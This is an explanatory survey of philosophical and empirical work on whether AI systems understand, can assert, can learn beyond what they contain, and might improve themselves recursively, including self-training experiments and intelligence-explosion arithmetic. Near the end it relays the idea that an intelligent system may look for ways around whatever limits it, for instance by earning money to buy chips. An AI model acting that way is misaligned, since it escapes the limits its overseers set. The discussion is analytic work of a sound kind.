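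In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a misleading answer its website chatbot had given about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that if machines aren't moral agents, and so can't be responsible for what they say, we can't take their word for anything in the way we take a person's. They follow Brandom in treating a claim as an action, which means that only a moral agent can give reasons in a discussion.

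On this view, a machine's output can still be good evidence. We believe a thermometer's reading without holding the thermometer to account, because we know how reliable it is. A doctor could trust a diagnostic program on the same basis, but couldn't treat it as a colleague who had vouched for the diagnosis, because standing, in this sense, is separate from reliability and skill.

Other philosophers think machines might qualify. *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (2021) observes that people already use the apparent claims of recommendation systems as premises for further claims, though these systems don't quite follow the rules people follow when they reason together. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's own theory to argue that the complexity of neural networks doesn't disqualify them from being rational agents. He argues that an AI system belongs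 among those who reason together if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also finds that Brandom's approach suits language models, because it explains meaning through how sentences support one another. It finds something like Brandom's norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings shape what a model produces. But it acknowledges difficulties. One is that Brandom treats whole claims as basic, while a model works with tokens and long lists of numbers. Having your behaviour adjusted is also different from answering for it, since a dog can learn from correction without being expected to defend what it did.

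In *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, Belshaw relays the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's intermediate position. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) is more sceptical. It holds that models only simulate assertion, and that even very sophisticated behaviour would not establish that they take part in the game.

Whether a simulated assertion is a real one depends on what sort of act an assertion is. A program that moves a bishop makes a real chess move, because a chess move is just a legal change in the position. But a program that prints "I bet you £100" hasn't bet anything unless somebody will pay if it loses. Assertion looks more like a chess move on Marchettoni's view and more like a bet on Fenoglio's. Brandom's talk of commitments favours the comparison with a bet, though most human speakers stake their credibility rather than money.

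Training could make a model better at the chess-like part. It could learn to keep track of what it has said, notice contradictions and withdraw claims it can't support. Continual learning might also give it something to lose. A model with fixed weights and no notes has no record on Tuesday of a promise it made on Monday, so there is little point in reproaching it.

But training alone couldn't give the model standing, which depends on how others treat the model. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it standing. Suppose an AI mushroom adviser held a licence, kept a public record of its mistakes and paid for any harm out of its own funds. If a penalty led it to reconsider its methods, it would start to resemble Dana. But if its owner paid the penalty and retrained it, the owner would be answering for its mistakes.

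### Problem solving without feeling

Brandom's account doesn't make sapience depend on feeling. Simonelli, a philosopher in a research group that Brandom co-leads, gave talks in 2025 titled "Sapience without Sentience". But according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't Dethrone Consciousness*, Pope Leo XIV has said in an encyclical that AI isn't conscious and can't understand even its own outputs. Many people share the intuition that there can't be understanding if nobody is there to do the understanding, but we can't infer from an intuition about the word "understanding" what a system without feelings would be unable to do.

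*Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models* (Kyambadde, 2023) makes a more specific argument about a system's ability to direct itself. In its example, a person feels hungry, sees an apple and eats it. They know from their hunger that their body needs food, and the hunger makes them want to find some. They know from their experience of seeing the apple that food is within reach, and their memory of enjoying apples helps them choose it. A robot could also find an apple and extract energy from it. But its designers decided what counts as an apple, why the robot should look for one and how it should do so, so they deserve much of the credit for solving the problem.

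The robot lacks what Kyambadde calls computational self-sufficiency. He points out that every undisputed example of general intelligence comes with experiences that help the creature learn about the world, care about it and act. Engineers have built excellent narrow systems without such experiences, but that early success doesn't guarantee that the same approach will lead to general intelligence.

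Medical cases give the argument some support. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even after others have told them what is dangerous, so being told about harm is a poor substitute for feeling it. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas can point to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. They usually do this only when an experimenter asks them to guess. Although they have the information, they don't tend to act on it unprompted, for example by reaching for an unseen glass of water when they are thirsty.

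These cases don't isolate feeling, though. People who can't feel pain also lack the nerve signals that normally steer people away from harm. In blindsight, the damage that removes the experience also disrupts how visual information spreads through the brain. Either the missing experience or the missing signals could explain the difference in behaviour. And all the creatures we know to have general intelligence share an evolutionary history, so they have many traits in common, such as being made of cells, that may have nothing to do with intelligence.

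Kyambadde himself doesn't think that a machine needs to feel anything. He argues that experiences function through four properties: we can identify them, tell them apart, have them as a continuous stream and notice them vary in strength. Physical states without feeling can also have these properties, and his example is the heat of an overheated laptop. Experiments in which blind people learn to use touch or sound in place of sight suggest to him that the particular feel of an experience isn't essential. He therefore proposes that engineers copy what experiences do. His thesis describes a simple agent that gets information about the world through sensory states and uses an internal model to direct its actions.

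So the thesis supports a weaker claim than the one about felt experience, namely that a self-directed system needs something that does the job of hunger or pain. A robot vacuum cleaner has a very simple version of this, since it returns to its charger when the battery runs low, and few people think it suffers. Its goal was chosen by engineers, but that can't be what separates it from us, because we didn't choose the hunger that evolution gave us. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, people can weigh hunger against other aims, as when they skip lunch to finish a job, but a more advanced machine might be able to do that too.

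Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) quotes a list of distinctions that allows for sapience without sentience, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do. According to the list, neuroscientists generally agree that intelligence can operate without consciousness. This gives only limited support to the idea of sapience without sentience, since people can accept that perception or calculation can happen without consciousness and still doubt that a whole self-directed life can.

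Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, more usefully separates experiential awareness from reflective self-consciousness, in which a subject takes a stand on how things are and revises it in light of reasons. Sapience, as most writers use the word, clearly involves the reflective kind. Anyone who says that it also requires sentience has to show why a system without experiences couldn't revise its beliefs for good reasons. Kyambadde's example doesn't show this, because a state with the same function as hunger could give the system the same reasons.

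If understanding requires feeling itself, nobody knows whether training could supply it. Some theories of consciousness hold that feeling depends on how a system processes information, in which case training might eventually produce it, perhaps by accident. If feeling depends on living tissue, as other theories hold, training a program would never be enough. But on Kyambadde's version, current machines lack a kind of competence, and the remedy is ordinary engineering: sensors, internal states that track the system's needs, and practice in acting on them.

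### If an AI outperformed people at everything

Searle's argument would still apply to a system that did every job better than any person could, including surgery, comedy and philosophy. The Chinese room already gives perfect answers, so no behaviour could count as evidence against him. He could still credit other people with understanding because their brains resemble his own, but he would have to deny it to an alien with a different biology until somebody worked out which causal powers produce understanding.

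The other arguments about meaning would be harder to defend. Harnad proposed that the right test for a machine was whether it could do everything people can do in the world, including with their bodies, and this system would pass. If it had learned only from text and could then take control of a robot body and build a shelter out of sticks, it would be hard to argue that it didn't know what "stick" referred to. Bender and Koller's argument would hold only if the system had needed something besides text.

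Fenoglio says his argument holds at any level of capability. But a system better than people at everything would make it harder to defend his claim that people alone decide what is correct. A mathematician who couldn't follow one of its proofs might ask a second AI system to check it. Fenoglio could reply that a person still has to decide whether to rely on the result. Patients also decide whether to rely on their doctors, though, and we don't conclude that doctors have no standing. His narrower point about responsibility would still hold, because even a system this capable wouldn't be answerable for its mistakes unless there was some way to hold it to account.

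A system that directed itself and handled new problems better than we do would most challenge the claim that general problem solving requires feeling, because that claim predicts that machines without feeling can't do this. Either feeling isn't necessary or the system feels, and we couldn't tell which from its performance alone. A defender could instead say that the system solves every problem without understanding any of them, but they would then have to give up that prediction.

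## Whether a system can learn what it does not already contain

An older doubt about self-taught machines is that a learner can't get more out of its own resources than they already contain. This doubt doesn't depend on any view about meaning, responsibility or feeling. Philosophers and psychologists have debated the same claim about children for decades. Researchers can now test a version of it on language models by training a model on its own answers and measuring whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

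### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing that hypothesis against examples. Someone learning the concept of a bachelor might test the hypothesis that a bachelor is an unmarried man. To do this, they must already be able to think about men and about being unmarried, so they build the new concept out of old ones.

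Most concepts don't seem to have parts in this way. Nobody has managed to define "red" in simpler terms, and Fodor thought the same was true of "giraffe" and "fork". The correct hypothesis about redness would then be "a thing is red if it is red", and a learner who can form that hypothesis already has the concept. Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate. He also made a more general claim, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already know. In 2008 he extended the argument to concepts that do have parts, arguing that anyone who can form the hypothesis about unmarried men can already think about bachelors.

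Few people believe that babies are born with the concept of a carburettor, but it is harder to say where the argument for innate concepts goes wrong. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post, defends the core of that argument, which is that induction always requires a hypothesis space, meaning a range of conclusions the learner can reach. This holds for neural networks too, because a network's design limits which functions it can compute. But a hypothesis space contains what a learner could come to represent, which may be far more than it represents now. Some setting of its weights might let an untrained network recognise giraffes, but it can't do so until training finds that setting. Training does this by adjusting the weights, without the network ever framing a hypothesis about giraffes.

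The psychologist Susan Carey agrees with Fodor that children start with a rich stock of innate concepts, but denies that all later concepts are combinations of these. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she defends a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Her best-known example is number. A small child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" much like a rhyme. Over many months, the child works out which words go with one, two and three objects. The child then notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and after that "five" and "seventeen" have exact meanings.

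Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children learn numbers this way and considers other ways words and symbols might help them. A follower of Fodor could also object that the child must already have had the idea of "one more", and that seventeen is just "one more" repeated. Even if that is true, practice with symbols let the child think about exactly seventeen things, which they couldn't do before. For machines, this gain in ability matters more than whether the new concept is built from old ones.

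Fodor's argument also assumes that anyone who frames a hypothesis must already have been able to frame it. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) objects that people sometimes do things by luck that they aren't able to do, as when a beginner hits a bullseye. Many cognitive scientists think minds generate hypotheses partly by random sampling. If they are right, a learner could stumble on a hypothesis, find that it fits, and only then gain the ability to use it. Language models also produce text by random sampling, so a model may solve a problem by luck once in a hundred attempts. If training then made that solution common, the model would have gained the ability to solve the problem.

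### What a system can work out without new observations

There is a mathematical version of the doubt, about information. Suppose a model produces text without any further contact with the world, and then trains on that text. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *D* everything that went into the model, including its training data and design, and *O* its output. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

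*I*(*W*; *O*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If nobody has ever measured the depth of a certain lake, and nothing in the data bears on it, a million pages of reasoning won't reveal how deep it is. Training on those pages won't help either.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could infer. For such a reasoner, the number 8,051 contains complete information about its prime factors, yet most people couldn't name them. Someone who works out that 8,051 is 83 × 97 has added no information, but anyone they tell can now use a fact they couldn't use before. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) make a similar distinction about cause and effect in *CauSim*. A person can know the laws of motion without knowing where a ball would have landed if someone had pushed it with a different force.

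A system with no new observations can therefore still have a lot to learn. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess followed entirely from the rules, and a new mathematical proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. EntiGraph, described earlier, helped a model by writing out relations that the original texts only implied. But even when an answer follows from what a system already has, the system needs some way to recognise it.

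### Why marking your own work can help

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, his statement would be true, so Ann would be a knight too. But then Ann's statement would also be true, making Ben a knave, which is a contradiction. So Ben must be a knave, and Ann is a knight because she told the truth about him.

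A knights-and-knaves puzzle with *n* people has 2ⁿ possible answers, which is four for two people and 256 for eight. Finding the right one may take a long search, but checking a proposed answer takes only one pass through the statements to confirm that every knight's is true and every knave's is false. If a model is likewise better at checking than at solving, it can write many solutions, keep the ones that pass its own check, and train on those.

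Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. One simple way to measure it is to take the accuracy of the answers the model accepts and subtract the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a share *a* of its answers is correct, and it accepts a share *r* of the correct ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

which is higher than *a* only when *r* is greater than *f*. Qi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. It accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so 55% of the accepted solutions were correct and the gap was only 5 points. After one round of training on its own verdicts, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong solutions, and the gap grew to about 28 points. So a weak judge can improve by practising on its own judgements,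 at least at first.

### Knights and knaves without an answer key

The term "self-improvement" covers several arrangements. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, as long as people don't have to keep labelling the data. Qi and colleagues studied a strict closed loop, in which the model gets puzzles without answers and has to produce all the solutions and feedback itself.

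For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and then, under different instructions, judged each one 16 times. In the standard version, a solution counted as correct if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", and as wrong if at least 60% were "wrong". The researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model to make the solutions counted as correct more likely than those counted as wrong, while keeping it close to its original state. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

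The researchers also tried more elaborate versions. In one, the model criticised and revised solutions, then trained on pairs in which a rejected solution had become an accepted one. In others, the researchers repeated the cycle with the improved model, or followed the easiest puzzles with puzzles about four or five people. For comparison, they trained the same model with verdicts based on the true answers.

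| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 75.8% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles then harder ones | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
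| True answers, easy puzzles then harder ones | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The closed loop worked, but its gains shrank quickly. Successive rounds took the model from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. With the true answers in place of its own verdicts, the model scored about 6 points higher after one round and 8.5 points higher after two stages.

The true answers helped because they were always right, while the model's own verdicts were often wrong. The true answers added no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, because the statements in a puzzle already determine its answer.

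The closed loop worked best as preparation. One round with the model's own verdicts followed by one with true answers reached 53.2%, practically the same as two rounds with true answers. The reverse order reached 48.0% at best.

With the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, revision came much closer to matching the gain from true answers. The model's score rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, compared with 53.6% after one round with true answers, and revision gave slightly better results on puzzles with six to eight people. This suggests that models need outside answers less as they get better at criticising their own work. But true answers added only 6 points for this model, so revision had a smaller gain to match, and the comparison covers only one round, whereas the smaller model gained a lot from a second.

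Revision did not improve a version with 1 billion weights, which stayed at 7.8%. It spoiled almost as many correct solutions as it fixed wrong ones. In a sample of 100 solutions, one step of revision by the 4-billion-weight model fixed 27 and spoiled 12. The outcome depends on model family as well as size. Qwen2.5-7B, from a different developer, rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% in a closed loop but reached 30.6% with true answers.

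### Sharpening

One explanation of these gains is that self-training sharpens a model, moving probability towards the answers it already gives most often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over five wrong ones. Sharpening would make it give the correct answer nearly every time. If it instead gave one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 10%, sharpening would make it more consistently wrong.

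Qi and colleagues tested this by giving the 4-billion-weight model 32 attempts at each puzzle. Before training, at least one attempt was correct on 78.0% of the puzzles. After three rounds of training on its own verdicts, that figure was 78.8%, while the model's accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%. So the model got much better at choosing solutions it could already produce, but hardly better at producing new ones.

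The improvement on harder puzzles fits this account. The best closed loop doubled the model's success rate on puzzles with six to eight people, though the model still failed about four in five. The original model already solved some of these puzzles, so the loop had an existing ability to strengthen.

Results on ordinary problems were weaker still. The researchers trained the model on 20,000 examples built from a collection of reasoning problems, many with no answer that software could check. Its score on MATH500, which contains competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on primary-school word problems fell very slightly. Qi and colleagues think the model probably couldn't judge open-ended solutions reliably, but the training material was also different, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

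### Labels that the model makes up

In R-Zero, a method Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. R-Zero treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct, whereas Absolute Zero uses software to work out the correct answer.

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers can help or hurt, depending on how accurate the model already is. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 70% of the time. If it makes nine independent attempts, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, so the majority answers are better training labels than its individual answers. But if it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time. Training on those labels would make the model worse, and nothing within the training process would reveal this.

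A loop can also lose knowledge that the model started with. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when researchers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones, an effect known as model collapse. Part of the cause is that samples omit rare expressions by chance. An expression that occurs on average once in 1,000 sentences will be missing from about 37% of 1,000-sentence samples. A new model that learns only from one of those samples won't learn the expression, and so can't pass it on.

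Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the original human text in the training data. Filtering also helps if the examples it keeps are better than the model's average output. Generating more examples alone doesn't solve the problem. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of self-made training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000, the gains tapered off, and scores on two of the tests fell slightly.

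### Letting code compute the answers

Astorga and colleagues still had the model write the problems, but they got the answers by running code. Their model writes simulators, which are small Python programs in which some variables determine others. If a program sets B to twice A and C to B plus one, running it with A changed to 4 shows that C would have been 9. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't rely on what it has read about them. It builds each simulator one variable at a time, because larger ones often fail when it writes them in a single step.

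In the self-improvement experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 180 simulators and then practised on them, starting with two variables and working up to eight. It had to predict what would happen if someone changed a variable or, given an observed outcome, work out what would have happened under different circumstances. The researchers ran the simulators to get the answers and trained the model only on its own correct solutions. It improved clearly on new simulators, by about as much as when the far stronger GPT-5 had written the practice material.

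After a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights practised on simulators made by GPT-5, its score on new simulators with nonsense names rose from 14.7% to 39.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% without this practice. On simulators with medical content, the small model's score rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, still far below GPT-5.5's 60.9%.

The models in this study never had to judge whether their own reasoning was right, a task that was the weak point in the knights-and-knaves experiment. To set a good problem, a model only had to write a program that ran and met the specification. So the difficulty with the closed loop came more from having models judge their own reasoning than from having them write their own problems.

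But the computed answers are true only of the simulator. This doesn't matter for nonsense words, where the aim is to practise reasoning, but it would matter if the model were supposed to learn medicine. Astorga and colleagues also had the 7-billion-weight model translate the NIH Stroke Scale, which doctors use to rate how severe a stroke is, into a program. Working step by step, it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts. The faulty programs would have produced precise answers based on a scale that differed from the real one. The researchers could recognise the failures because they had checked a reference version by hand.

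### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Sharpening may not be confined to models that mark their own work. Even when a perfect verifier provides the reward, reinforcement learning might only help a model find answers that it could already reach. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

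pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (its pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 60%, that is a gain of 59 points, but pass@256 can rise by only about 8. So if training mostly makes rare successes common, the gap between the trained and original models will be large on a single attempt and very small over hundreds.

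Yue and colleagues reported this pattern for mathematics in 2025. Scores for the original models and the versions trained with reinforcement learning converged as the number of attempts grew. The team concluded that training had changed how likely the models were to produce solutions the originals could already find, without adding new ones.

Whether a system can learn what it does not already contain depends on what counts as already being within its reach. In ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any text that fits in its context, including proofs nobody has thought of. If that counted as being within reach, no training could ever add an ability. This standard is too loose, because someone typing at random would also eventually produce a sonnet, and we wouldn't say that person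 can write sonnets.

Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model sometimes produces, so a more useful standard is whether the model succeeds within a practical number of attempts. If it makes 80 attempts at a problem during training and has a 1% chance each time, it will succeed at least once about 55% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, it almost certainly won't. So reinforcement learning can make occasional successes reliable, but it needs an easier route to solutions the model finds much more rarely.

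### Agents that look things up

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the result for mathematics doesn't hold for agents that use tools. They propose a measure called PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* rounds of interaction with the environment. *T* matters for a question like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to identify the director before it can look up the nationality, so more attempts with a single search each wouldn't be enough.

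They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, one by imitating expert solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Neither version trained on mathematics, which served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was available.

| Problems | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved / no longer solved after reinforcement learning |
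|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the linked searches, the original model did slightly better on a single attempt, scoring 36.3% against 33.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts and was furthest ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

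The evidence for new abilities is thin, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems moved in each direction without any training in mathematics, which shows how easily such changes happen by chance. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about 7% of the time.

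The comparison between the two training methods is stronger evidence. On linked searches, reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning didn't. Imitation cut the average number of different search sequences per problem from 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 45.5.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly gave more weight to strategies the original model already had. Their explanation is therefore closer to Yue and colleagues' than the paper's main result suggests.

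### Combining old skills

Strengthening existing skills can still produce a new ability when a task combines several of them. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and a model has an independent 1% chance of applying each correctly. It will get both right about once in 10,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 2.5%. If training on easier problems raises each chance to 90%, the model will solve the combined problem 81% of the time, even though it already had both skills before training.

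Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked for such combinations in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from given numbers. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of the puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

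Larger puzzles might just need more steps of a familiar kind, so the researchers also removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C or one of its four-number extensions. Before training, the smallest model could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with many more attempts. After training on the other puzzles, it learned to use the missing forms correctly.

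Amplifying successful solutions to the training puzzles is not enough to explain this improvement. No training puzzle called for the missing forms, so the improvement must have carried over from practice on other forms. A strict defender of the view that training only amplifies could still claim this result, because "very rarely" isn't never.

Some combinations remained difficult. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a player can use 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has worked out the bracket. In four-number puzzles, the smallest model was right about 61% of the time when it used division with this shape, compared with about 88% when the division had two numbers on each side.

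*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model has to know before it can combine skills. The study used invented biographies so that the model couldn't have read the facts elsewhere. Some questions needed only facts stored in the model's weights, some needed only facts given in its context, and some needed both. One question of the last kind asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The context names the new editor, and the model has to remember the rest.

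The researchers compared two kinds of supervised training, in which the model learns from worked answers. A model trained directly on mixed questions got 90% right on familiar chains of relations, but only 18% when the test included a relation absent from its training questions. A model trained on the two skills separately got 35% and 24% on the same tests. The researchers then gave both models reinforcement learning on mixed questions. The model that had learned the skills separately improved greatly, including on unfamiliar relations, while the other barely improved. Models that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalise well either.

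This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can combine skills in new ways when a system already has them. But the separate skills already included reasoning through chains of two to five facts. The new part was switching between memory and context within a chain, a smaller step than learning to reason in chains at all.

Practising single steps doesn't seem to be enough for a model to learn to combine them, even with reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with models trained on sequences of operations. Training on sequences largely preserved or improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations often brought little improvement on sequences, especially when the model had to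 alternate between inserting and deleting. The difference was greatest on tasks where several branches of a calculation had to be combined at the end. On those tasks, models trained on single steps got almost all of the single steps right, but their accuracy on whole tasks soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

Small errors account for part of this. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. It also has to carry the result of each step into the next, which it never practises if every exercise ends after one step. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the model in the biography experiment learned to combine its skills only when it practised on mixed questions. In both studies, people designed the combined tasks and software marked the answers. A system could set such tasks for itself, as Absolute Zero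 does for small programs, wherever it has a reliable way to check the results.

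## Whether self-improvement would bring a sudden rise in ability

A system could set itself the task of building a better version of itself. If each version were better at this than the last, its abilities might rise very quickly. Alan Turing raised a similar possibility in 1950 while answering an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds for a while and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

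Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance this causes dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but keeps growing if the pile is large enough. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received, while a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

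In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as an open quantitative question. A machine might design a better successor, but the improvement might be too small to keep the process going.

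### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose people make an improvement to an AI system worth one unit of ability, and the improved system finds a further improvement worth *r* units. That gain then yields *r* times as much again, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

Feedback doubles the original gain when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit.

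| *r* | Total after 3 rounds of feedback | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | No limit |

After three rounds, a process that will eventually stall at ten times the original gain looks much like one that will never stall, so we can't distinguish them from a short run of fast progress. The formula also assumes that *r* stays constant, but in practice it could start above 1 and then fall.

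The formula also doesn't include time. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team plenty of time to shut the reactor down. It doubled this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the other neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

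For AI, a round of feedback might mean training a new model, which takes months, or editing a harness, which can take minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the length of a round matters more than most models of self-improvement recognise. Economists often write the growth of ability *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵐ

If *m* is 1, growth is exponential. If *m* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite by a definite date, but this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. If each round of improvement takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite even if it squares every week.

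Self-improvement could give an infinite result in a finite time only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Nobody expects this to happen, because making the chips still takes time. But growth could be faster than exponential for a while without approaching infinity, and most people would still consider that sudden.

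### What would lower the return

The most familiar reason for *r* to fall is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. A smarter system would also face harder problems than its predecessor, which would already have solved the easier ones.

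Another reason is that research has several stages, and speeding up one doesn't speed up the others. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times faster. The project then takes 40.6% as long as before, so it goes about 2.5 times faster, and speeding up the coding further would hardly help. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

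Experiments may be a tighter constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If most ideas need testing at that scale, a million AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Good data could also run short.

Some improvements also have low limits. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double. And if AI can improve only part of a process, the rest soon accounts for most of the resources used. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the first stage's compute tenfold, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut to that stage brings the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which could look like an explosion while it lasted.

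The obstacles to a sudden rise in ability aren't fixed. Yudkowsky notes that a heap of uranium won't push out the control rod that slows its reaction, whereas an intelligent system may look for ways around whatever limits it. It might design experiments that need fewer chips, or earn money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues include earning money to buy chips in their model, though they expect it to work more slowly than improving software.

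### Programs that changed their own methods

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a self-modifying program around 1980. His earlier program, AM, began with elementary ideas about sets and roughly 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ideas. One rule was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring. AM arrived at prime numbers, but then produced less and less of interest. Lenat thought its rules suited the ideas it had started with but not the ones it had reached.

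Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could therefore use some of its rules to study, test and rewrite others. It helped him win a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary spaceships in 1981 and again in 1982. Each morning he discarded its unpromising results, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

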